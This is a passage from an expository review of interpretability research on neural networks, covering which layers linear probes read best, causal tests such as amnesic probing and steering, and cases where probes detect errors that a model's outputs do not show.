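In Pythia, prompt entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers. The dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger versions. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each token from the ones before it. Results from image models support this explanation. In AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, entropy dipped and ImageNet accuracy peaked in the middle layers. In four vision transformers trained with other methods, accuracy rose until the last layer.

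The dip can't fully explain why middle layers do better, because BERT's middle layers also beat its last layer and BERT has no dip. A simpler explanation for BERT is that its last layers specialize in the pretraining task. Skean and colleagues also report that the statistics correlate strongly with task scores across the 24 layers of a Pythia model. That is weak evidence, since two curves that change smoothly over 24 layers can correlate strongly for unrelated reasons.

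The choice of classifier can matter more than the choice of layer. In *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026) averaged each layer of a frozen model over all tokens, then tested several ways to use the layers. The table shows their results, averaged over five text classification tasks.

| Model | Last layer (%) | Best single layer (%) | Nonlinear network on the last layer (%) | Network combining all layers (%) |
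|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 57.0 | 60.5 | 74.7 | 87.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 54.7 | 61.8 | 81.9 | 88.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 60.3 | 64.9 | 84.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8 | 63.6 | 78.4 | 87.3 |

Picking the best layer gained 3 to 15 points, but training a small nonlinear network on the last layer gained 18 to 30. Much of the information that seems to be missing from the last layer is therefore still there, in a form the simpler evaluation doesn't detect. The methods may also differ in the amount of training, so the classifier's form may not explain the entire gain. Combining all layers worked best, and Ulanovski and colleagues found that the layers contributed about equally to the predictions. These results come from single runs, but the differences are large.

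### The best layer depends on the readout

Batra and colleagues looked for the best layer in 25 models on 13 datasets. They plotted 617 curves of probe score against depth, one for each tested combination of model, dataset, readout and probe type, and noted whether each curve peaked in the first, middle or final third of the network.

| Readout | Curves | Early peak (%) | Middle peak (%) | Late peak (%) |
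|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens (mean pooling) | 144 | 61.1 | 9.7 | 29.2 |
| CLS token | 244 | 11.1 | 22.1 | 66.8 |
| Last token | 150 | 33.3 | 28.0 | 38.7 |
| Combined averages of two sentences | 79 | 22.8 | 38.0 | 39.2 |

The CLS token is a marker that BERT-type models place at the start of every input, and its vector often serves as a summary of the text. At layer 0 this vector is the same for every text, so a probe on it performs no better than guessing. It becomes informative as attention brings in information from the other positions, which takes several layers. An average over all token vectors includes information about the words from layer 0, and for tasks such as recognizing the topic of a news story, the words alone provide much of the information needed.

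The percentages in the table don't isolate the effect of the readout, because Batra and colleagues used mean pooling only on classification tasks, where early peaks were most common. But even within classification, 61% of the mean-pooling curves peaked early, compared with 23% for the other two readouts. With the same model, dataset and probe, mean pooling also scored an average of 8.3 percentage points higher than the CLS token.

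Pretraining also affects where the peak falls. The median peak was 17% of the way through encoder-decoder models such as T5, 54% through GPT-type models and 73% through BERT-type encoders. However, each group had a different mix of tasks and readouts, so these medians aren't directly comparable.

A peak can also be nearly meaningless when the curve is almost flat. For one group of GPT-type models on multiple-choice questions, fewer than half the curves peaked in the first third of the layers, but every curve came within one percentage point of its best score there. These curves used the CLS readout. If that readout took the first position, it contained almost nothing about the question, because GPT-type models can't pass information from later tokens to earlier ones. We would then expect a flat curve whatever the model had learned.

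### Choosing a layer without labels

Since the best layer varies so much, finding it usually requires labeled data and a probe at every layer. Batra and colleagues propose a substitute, the Stable Geometry Index, that needs only unlabeled text. It scores each layer by adding four terms, after rescaling most of the underlying measurements across the layers of the model:

- a term for singular values that do *not* follow a power law, meaning that a plot of their logarithms against the logarithms of their ranks is far from a straight line;
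- a term for high effective rank;
- a term for stability, which rewards a small ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, and also a high intrinsic dimension;
- a depth bonus proportional to $d^4(1-d)$, where $d$ is the layer's position as a fraction of the network's depth. The bonus is highest at $d = 0.8$.

The index was tested in the same 383 settings as effective rank and intrinsic dimension, which cover 12 BERT-type encoders. The layer it selected beat the last layer by an average of 1.20 percentage points, or 40% of the maximum possible gain of 3.00 points. The selected layer was among the three best in 52% of settings, while the last layer was among them in 39%.

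Part of this success comes from the depth bonus, since the gain fell to 0.73 points without it. Applying the bonus requires no labels, but its shape reflects earlier probing studies that did use them. Batra and colleagues also compared variants of the formula on the same 383 settings, so the 40% may be somewhat optimistic if those comparisons guided the design.

The index helped little with GPT-type models, the kind behind most current chatbots, gaining only 0.11 of a possible 1.60 points (about 7%). Those tests covered only multiple-choice questions and mostly very small models. For a newer 4-billion-parameter model, it gained 0.89 of a possible 3.79 points, but in only six comparisons.

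### One addition, followed through the layers

Arithmetic suits a close look at a single computation because an analyst can write down its intermediate quantities in advance. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model that solved 97% of additions with numbers of up to six digits. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 123+456 = ", and Yan trained linear probes on the last position of the prompt, just before the model began its answer.

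Yan also used the *logit lens*, which needs no training. It multiplies an intermediate layer's representation by the model's output matrix, as if that layer were the last, and shows which token would score highest.

| Quantity | When it becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Form of the problem ($a+b$, $b+a$ or $a+a$, with $a > b$) | Nearly 100% by layer 14 on four-digit numbers, with a probe trained on two-digit ones |
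| Whether the ones, tens or hundreds produce a carry | Rises from layer 14 and is nearly 100% by layer 19 |
| The sum, within a range such as 500–509 | Near chance up to layer 8, rises sharply around layer 16 and is nearly 100% from layer 19 |
| Each digit of a three-digit sum | High and stable after about layer 28 |
| Correct answer as the top token (logit lens) | First happens between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30 |

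Yan interprets this as four stages, in which the model first represents the form of the problem, then computes the carries and the sum, then represents the result digit by digit, and finally prepares the output. Yan takes this order as evidence that the model computes the answer rather than recalling it.

It is doubtful that the model computes the sum first and then its digits. The numbers from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so the probe for the sum, which succeeded by layer 19, was in effect a probe for the ones digit. The digit probes succeeded at later layers, but their task was harder because one set of hyperplanes had to work for three-digit sums in general. The difference in layers may therefore come from the two datasets.

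A readable carry also doesn't prove that the model carries digits the way people do on paper. Adding three-digit numbers produces a carry out of the hundreds column exactly when the sum is at least 1,000, so a probe could detect this carry in a layer that represents only the rough size of the sum. Since the carries and the sum became readable at about the same layers, the curves can't show which came first. To find out whether the model uses the carry, researchers have to change it inside the network, as in the causal tests of the next section.

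The evidence for a gap between probes and the logit lens is stronger. By layer 19, a linear probe could identify the answer from ten candidates almost perfectly, but the model's output matrix never ranked the right token first before layer 23. The answer is apparently present for several layers in a form that the output matrix can't yet use.

Yan also tested whether a probe for the hundreds digit of a sum works for other operations. Without retraining, its best accuracy was above 80% on products and between 60% and 70% on differences, compared with 10% by chance. The model thus seems to represent the digits of a result in partly the same way across operations.

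### Cross-condition generalization

Yan's last test is an informal version of cross-condition generalization, a method from neuroscience. The analyst trains a probe under some conditions and tests it under others. An ordinary held-out test uses new examples from the training conditions, so a probe can pass it by combining separate rules for each condition.

Suppose a probe must tell context 1 from context 2, and each context occurs with two words, A and B:

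| | A, context 1 | A, context 2 | B, context 1 | B, context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Separate directions | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

A linear probe trained on all four points separates the contexts perfectly in both rows. If the probe is trained only on word A, in the first row it learns to use the second coordinate, which also works for B. In the second row it learns to use the first coordinate, which is 0 for both of B's points, so it cannot separate B's contexts.

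*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses this method to study how models adapt to a hidden change of rules. A model reads a made-up word such as "baf", answers "left" or "right", and then reads its reward, which is $5 or $25 for a correct answer and $0 for a wrong one. The task has four words and two hidden contexts. Every 15 to 32 trials, the context switches without warning and the correct answer for every word flips. Someone who understands this structure can reverse all four answers after one mistake, while someone who has memorized each word separately must relearn them one by one.

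Zeng and Wang tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for this kind of inference. They counted a session as showing it if the model answered above chance on the first *different* word after the mistake. Only 16% of sessions met this standard, and the share was higher for larger models.

They sorted the representations into eight conditions, four in each context, defined by context, correct answer and size of reward. They trained a linear classifier on three conditions from each context, tested it on the remaining pair, and averaged the results over all 4 × 4 = 16 ways of choosing that pair. They also ran a simpler version, which trains on one pair of words and tests on another, as in the example above. A third measure, the *parallelism score*, is the average cosine between the difference vectors from one context to the other. In the example, it is 1 for the first row and 0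 for the second.

| Predicting context across words | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Cross-condition accuracy | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

A probe could read word identity well in the lower layers and about equally well in the higher ones, but context became easier to read with depth. Context generalized best in the top third of the layers (excluding the last), where cross-condition accuracy was 0.814 without inference and 0.916 with it. This makes sense because the word is in the input, while the model has to work out the context from the history of answers and rewards.

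The results are weaker evidence for a special geometry of inference than Zeng and Wang suggest. Even without inference, cross-condition accuracy was only 3.4 points below ordinary accuracy, so the context code already generalized well across words. With inference, both accuracies rose by similar amounts, so the main difference between the sessions may be that context was easier to read overall. More of the sessions with inference also came from larger models, so model size could explain part of the difference.

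To investigate causation, Zeng and Wang trained the models further. Ordinary training on sequences from the task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 76%, and cross-condition accuracy for context from 0.591 to 0.666. They then trained the original models on a loss that only pushed the difference vectors to be parallel, and the share of sessions with inference reached 43%. Applying this loss to the lower layers alone had little effect, while applying it to the middle or higher layers helped much more. However, the loss groups the representations by their true context, correct answer and reward, so it also gives the model information about the task, which could account for some of the improvement.

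### A proposed law for next-token prediction

All the measurements so far use properties that a researcher chose. GPT-type models train directly only on predicting the next token, so the next token is the closest equivalent to an image classifier's labels. In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) looked for a language-model counterpart to their law of equal separation for image classifiers.

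They number the tokens in the model's vocabulary and fit a linear regression that predicts the number $x$ of the next token from the representation at a layer. The *prediction residual* is the share of variance that the regression leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\sum (x - \hat x)^2}{\sum (x - \bar x)^2},$$

where $\hat x$ is the regression's prediction and $\bar x$ is the average token number. The proposed law is that every layer multiplies the residual by about the same factor $\rho$:

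$$\mathrm{PR}_l \approx \rho^{\,l-1}\,\mathrm{PR}_1.$$

It fit GPT-1, GPT-2, several generations of Llama, Mistral, phi, and two architectures without standard attention, RWKV and Mamba. The correlations between $\log \mathrm{PR}$ and layer number were −0.98 or stronger. In Pythia-1B, the residual could rise with depth before training, and the pattern appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps.

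Token numbers are a strange regression target because they are labels, not quantities. If the right token is number 500, a prediction of 501 has very little error, even if the two tokens have nothing in common. But the usual method of building a vocabulary tends to give common pieces of text low numbers, so the regression may be predicting roughly how common the next token is. When He and Su shuffled the numbering, the residual still fell with depth, but the law was no longer clear. The same happened when they used separation fuzziness, which treats every token as a class.

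The equal factors are also hard to verify because the residual changes so little. In GPT-1, $\rho$ is about 0.993, so the residual falls by only about 7% over 12 layers. Over such a small range, multiplying by a constant factor and subtracting a constant amount give almost identical curves, which differ by at most about 1% of the total fall. The data therefore don't show which describes GPT-1 better.

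The results also depend on the choice of text. For each model, He and Su used whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest correlation. On a less suitable collection, the residual still fell, but the pattern was unclear in the four models they show. They also fitted and scored the regression on the same tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama-1, they had at most 51,200 tokens for 5,120 dimensions, so a regression could explain about 10% of the variance even in random numbers. This affects every layer equally, so it makes the predictions look better than they are but doesn't create the trend.

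The law does not extend to all language models. BERT and its variant RoBERTa showed no pattern when predicting the next token and a noisy one when predicting masked words, the task they were trained on. T5 showed no pattern on either next-token prediction or its own training task. He and Su suggest that this may support next-token prediction as a training task, but the models differ in many other ways.

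The direction of the trend is the safer finding. He and Su also used each position's representation to predict the numerical IDs of other tokens. In the four models they show, the prediction residual fell with depth for the next two tokens but rose for the current and previous tokens.

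## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A linear probe could detect from Llama's middle layers whether an addition produces a carry, but its accuracy could not show whether the model used the carry to compute the answer. A probe result can prompt three different claims: that a layer contains a property, that a linear classifier can decode it, and that later layers use it. A property can be present without being linearly decodable, like the XOR label at the input. Even a linearly decodable property can have no effect on the output. Control tasks only test what the probe can memorize, so they don't show whether the network uses the property.

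### A probe that reads a correlate

Suppose a layer holds two numbers for each prefix of a bracket sequence, the number of brackets opened so far and the number closed. Nesting depth is the first number minus the second, so a linear probe with weights 1 and −1 predicts depth perfectly. The probe's success doesn't show that the network keeps track of how the brackets nest. The prefixes "([" and "[(" both give the point (2, 0), although a closing bracket that comes next must be "]" after the first and ")" after the second. The layer doesn't contain the order of the open brackets, so no probe could recover it. If the next layer gives both numbers a weight of zero, the network doesn't use the depth either.

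Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks on this depth task and confirmed that the difference in counts gave the right label at all 17,844 positions checked. In ordinary text, correlates match the label less exactly, but a probe for past tense could still rely on words such as "yesterday", and a held-out test on similar sentences wouldn't reveal this.

### Properties that the task does not need

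Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built tasks for which a given property was useless. They started from natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From a collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network classify them. They made similar sets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the full collection.

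They then trained probes on sentences that varied in the property. The table shows the results for a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the words of a sentence. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy, mixed training sentences (%) | Probe accuracy, property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
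| Singular or plural object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full collection but started from random word vectors, probe accuracy for tense dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random starting vectors, holding tense constant barely changed probe accuracy (63.1%, compared with 63.8% with mixed sentences).

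The networks didn't need to encode tense for these tasks, but they had no reason to discard it either, since it never varied during training. In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues tested an irrelevant feature that did vary. The networks had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and a random half of the strings also had the letter c inserted. The c had no bearing on the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information, so a network with spare capacity may simply pass on information it doesn't need.

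### Removing a property and watching the output

A direct test of use is to remove the property and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from a layer.
2. Project out the directions that the classifier uses. For a single direction $\hat w$ of length 1, this replaces each representation $h$ with $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\hat w$.
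3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Feed the altered representations to the rest of the network and measure its performance.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection. Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which feeds directly into word prediction. Before they removed any directions, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time when the words were visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

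| Property | Probe accuracy / most common label (%) | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 / 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 / 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 / 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 / 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
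| Start of a phrase | 85.1 / 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 / 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can read but the final prediction step doesn't use. Removing them raised accuracy slightly. Earlier layers may still have used them, since the test covers only what comes after the altered layer.

The evidence that BERT uses the 12 parts of speech is also good, because removing them lowered performance by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by about 4. The evidence is weak for grammatical relations. The procedure deleted almost the whole layer and lowered performance by 87 points, but deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by 82.

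Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the output step. Word accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

They then removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one layer at a time. When the words were visible, a probe could read their parts of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but removal did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where performance fell by 41 points. This conflicts with the pipeline account, which places parts of speech in BERT's early layers. When a placeholder hid the word, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read parts of speech best toward the end.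 The layers where a probe reads a property best can therefore differ from the layers where removing it does the most damage.

However, a small effect from removing a property at an early layer is hard to interpret, because later layers can rebuild the property. With the words visible, removing it at any of the first seven layers lowered the scores of probes on the following layers by only 6 to 13 points.

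### When removal leaves the property in place

Many studies skip the repetition and delete only the single direction that one probe found. Jiang shows why this is not enough. Suppose a layer stores a label $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ without loss from the second coordinate. The network's output collapses if it relies on the first coordinate and stays the same if it relies on the second. The layer still contains the label either way, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

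Jiang tested this on four-layer networks with 128 units per layer, including transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models. After one direction was deleted, a retrained probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then compared single deletions with the repeated procedure on two tasks, parity (whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far) and tracking a series of permutations. Deleting one direction lowered the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal lowered it by 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing equally many random directions lowered it by at most 4%. In those nine combinations, most of the networks' accuracy above chance depended on representations that had looked unused after a single deletion.

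In most of the networks, the repeated procedure reached its cap of 100 removed directions before probes fell to chance. On bracket depth, removing 100 random directions out of 128 lowered the accuracy above chance by 31–64%, so Jiang compares probe directions with random ones at 32 directions. Removing 32 probe directions lowered the transformer's accuracy above chance by 83%, compared with 4% for random ones. Because the procedure removes only what linear probes can find, a property may survive in nonlinear form.

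Deleting a direction can also push a representation outside the range the network has learned to handle. If a coordinate is always 9 or 11, setting it to 0 gives the next layer a value it has never received, and any damage may come from that unfamiliar value rather than from the lost distinction. Setting it to the average of 10 removes the distinction and stays within the usual range. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) defines its deletions relative to the mean. The weight-reset test on image classifiers had a weakness similar to that of setting a coordinate to 0, since it gave the final classifier inputs it had not adapted to.

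*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) turns these concerns into two checks. After a property is completely removed, a separate probe should give every value of that property the same probability, and its predictions for other properties should not change. Retraining a probe on the altered layer, as Jiang recommends, is a version of the first check that takes little compute.

Jiang also deleted the probe's direction at each layer of pretrained models after fine-tuning them on bracket depth. In a 24-layer Mamba model, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, but deleting its direction there lowered performance by only 0.7 points, compared with 46 points at layer 19. In two Pythia models, deletion also did the most damage well before the layer where the probe was most accurate. These deletions measure how fragile a layer is to the loss of one direction, so they don't locate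 the computation. But they show that the best layer for a probe can be a poor guide to where an intervention will matter.

### Steering with a probe's direction

An experimenter can also add a property rather than remove it, by pushing the representation along a direction, and then check whether the output changes to match. The probe's weight vector may be a poor choice of direction for this, even if it is the one that best detects the property.

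Suppose a layer stores $h = (y + 3n,\ n)$, where $y$ is 1 or −1 and $n$ is noise with mean 0. A probe with weights (1, −3) cancels the noise and reads $y$ exactly, but the class means differ only along the first coordinate. If we push $h$ along (1, −3), the component along the first coordinate is 32% of the push's length, and the other component is along a coordinate that contains only noise. The effect of the push depends on how the next layer uses $h$, which we can learn only by experiment. The push is inefficient if the next layer reads the first coordinate alone, but works very well if that layer cancels the noise as the probe does.

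Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran that experiment on three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a whole family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (SS_w + \lambda I)^{-1}(\bar x_1 - \bar x_0),$$

where $SS_w$ is the within-class scatter matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_0$ are the two class means. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects for noise, as (1, −3) does above. A very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference between the means. Some directions may change the output only because they disrupt the model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all of them at strengths that altered its predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

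For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, while the mean difference had only 0.60–0.89. Steering, however, worked best with directions nearer the mean difference. The best directions for probing and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them did better than both. That extra gain mostly shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering.

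A weak steering effect is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores a property, because the experimenter may have steered the activations in the wrong direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas had already avoided using probe weights as steering directions for this reason in their work on chains of thought.

Pushing a layer's activations along a probe's direction can also have a strong effect on the output when the network does not use what the probe reads. Suppose the first coordinate of a layer carries $y$ but the network never uses it, while the second is always 0 in normal operation but would change the output if it moved. A probe along the direction (1, 1) reads $y$ perfectly, and pushing along that direction changes the output entirely through the second coordinate. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues (2024) on interventions that succeed through such dormant pathways.

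Steering experiments also need random directions as a control. Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward answering "I don't know". Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering raised the share of abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points, but a random direction with the same side effect on neutral text also raised it by 1 to 9 points.

Another test breaks the probe's direction into parts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a true/false probe in Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a long learned list. The paper ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's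 answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. The 27% partly reflects how the features were selected, since they were chosen in part because the output was sensitive to them. The 6% is more informative because it shows that much of what the probe weighted heavily had little influence on the answer.

### Overlooking what the network uses

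The opposite mistake is to miss a property that the network depends on. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, demonstrated it with a four-layer network that received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs to compute:

- **Easy feature:** the value of one input, $A$.
- **Hard feature:** whether the sum of four other inputs is odd, $(W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$.

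The remaining inputs were noise. The trained network got both outputs right on every held-out example. It computed each output from the last hidden layer with the same kind of linear step, so the two features had equivalent roles in that layer.

To measure how strongly the layer represented a feature $f$, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from the feature, which reverses the direction of a probe. The share of variance explained is

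$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f f(x) - h(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x)\rVert^2},$$

where $h(x)$ is the representation of input $x$ after subtracting the mean, and $W_f$ is the best linear predictor. The easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

Learning order explains part of the gap. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance devoted to it kept growing long afterward. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a nonlinear feature can be computed in many ways. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each way produces different hidden activations, and a network can spread the computation over several ways.

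The hard feature accounted for so little variance that it was not visible in the first two principal components, where the inputs formed two clean clusters according to the easy feature. An analyst who looked only at these components would conclude that the network computes something very simple. A linear probe would have found the hard feature, because the output step reads it linearly, but only if the analyst had thought to look for it.

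Similarity measures are misleading in the same way. Suppose a layer represents an easy feature with variance 10 and a hard feature with variance 1, each along its own direction. Its linear CKA is $10/\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} = 0.995$ with a layer that represents only the easy feature, but 0.0995 with a layer that represents only the hard one, although the first network computes both equally well. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Representation biases* for representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between inputs in two networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature. Networks trained only on hard features could even look less similar to one another than to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs. High similarity between two systems may therefore mean only that they share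 their simplest features.

### Encrypted computation and a working standard

The 2025 paper also discusses homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case of computation without readable structure. In a toy version, someone encrypts 3 and 4 by adding a secret key to each and keeping only the last digit. With keys 9 and 5, the encrypted digits are 2 and 9. Someone without the keys can add these and keep the last digit, which is 1. The key holder then subtracts the sum of the keys, 14, counting down from 1 and wrapping from 0 back to 9, and gets 7, the sum of 3 and 4. With fresh random keys each time, the encrypted digits look random, and a probe without the keys could do no better than guessing. Real schemes extend this from addition to arbitrary calculations.

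A system can thus compute with a quantity at every step without ever holding it in a form that standard analyses can read. This does not show that trained networks work this way. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar pressures may push networks toward simpler formats.

They accept a practical standard used by some neuroscientists. A pattern of activity counts as representing a property if an observer can reliably decode the property from it and if changing the pattern changes behavior in the expected way. Both features in their controlled network met this standard. The standard is a reasonable test of whether a network uses a property, provided that the intervention passes the checks above.

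The standard doesn't show that the list of properties is complete. Researchers usually use the same tools, which are biased toward easy features, to choose what to intervene on, and a strong intervention can hide other mechanisms that contribute. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the system's behavior. In the two-feature network, this would show that the easy feature explains only one of the two outputs.

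### When a linear probe fails

A network may encode a property nonlinearly, so a failed linear probe doesn't show that the property is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several nonlinear codes that researchers have found, including concentric codes for token position in recurrent networks and circular codes for days of the week in language models.

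A probe may also fail because the researcher's labels don't match the way the network represents the property. One of the survey's examples is a language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for telling black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% in a middle layer. The two labelings are related by XOR, because a piece is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. A layer can therefore encode both ownership and whose turn it is linearly without color being linearly decodable.

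The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak version, which covers only some. The nonlinear codes count against the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the features they meant.

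The survey concludes that whether the hypothesis is true is not a well-defined question in general. A testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. It also has to state whether it concerns the formation of a representation or its use. For formation, Lee and colleagues require a linear readout whose average loss on the data is within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\ y(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

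where $y(x)$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the loss. For use, a specified intervention on the layer must produce the corresponding change in the output. This is a useful discipline, though researchers need to fix $\varepsilon$ in advance, or almost any probe result could pass.

### Errors that confidence does not show

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found a strong signal inside language models that barely showed in their outputs. They gave the models arithmetic problems with two to four steps, in which an earlier answer in the conversation was either correct or wrong. The wrong answers were of five types, including adding 1 to the right value, multiplying it by 10 and using the wrong unit. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

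A linear probe on the best layer distinguished corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. Uncertainty measures computed from the models' next-token probabilities reached at most 0.57–0.69. The models without extended reasoning never hedged in their written answers. When asked for a confidence score, models almost always gave extreme values, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as those with low scores. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap for questions about which of two things causes the other, where probes can read a distinction that the models' yes-or-no answers don't reflect.

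Two controls support the probe result. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, so the probe had not memorized particular problems. Goel and colleagues also trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth. It scored above 0.91 every time, which is good evidence that different kinds of error share a signal. They also point out that the AUROC was exactly 0.5 on the last token's input vector, before any layer had processed it. This is weaker support, because that vector represents only the token itself, so a probe on it could not detect even an obvious clue elsewhere in the text.

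The same probes could not predict which corrupted conversations would end in a wrong answer that the model would otherwise have got right (AUROC 0.47–0.53). The models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems and corruption lowered that by just 4–8 points, so there were few such failures to predict and the estimate is probably imprecise.

Goel and colleagues also had the model redo the suspicious step. This reduced the probe's alarm rate from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve accordingly. The signal may not directly cause the wrong answers, although models that fail most clean problems would get many of these wrong anyway. Goel and colleagues claim only that the error is decodable, and leave changing the activations to future work.
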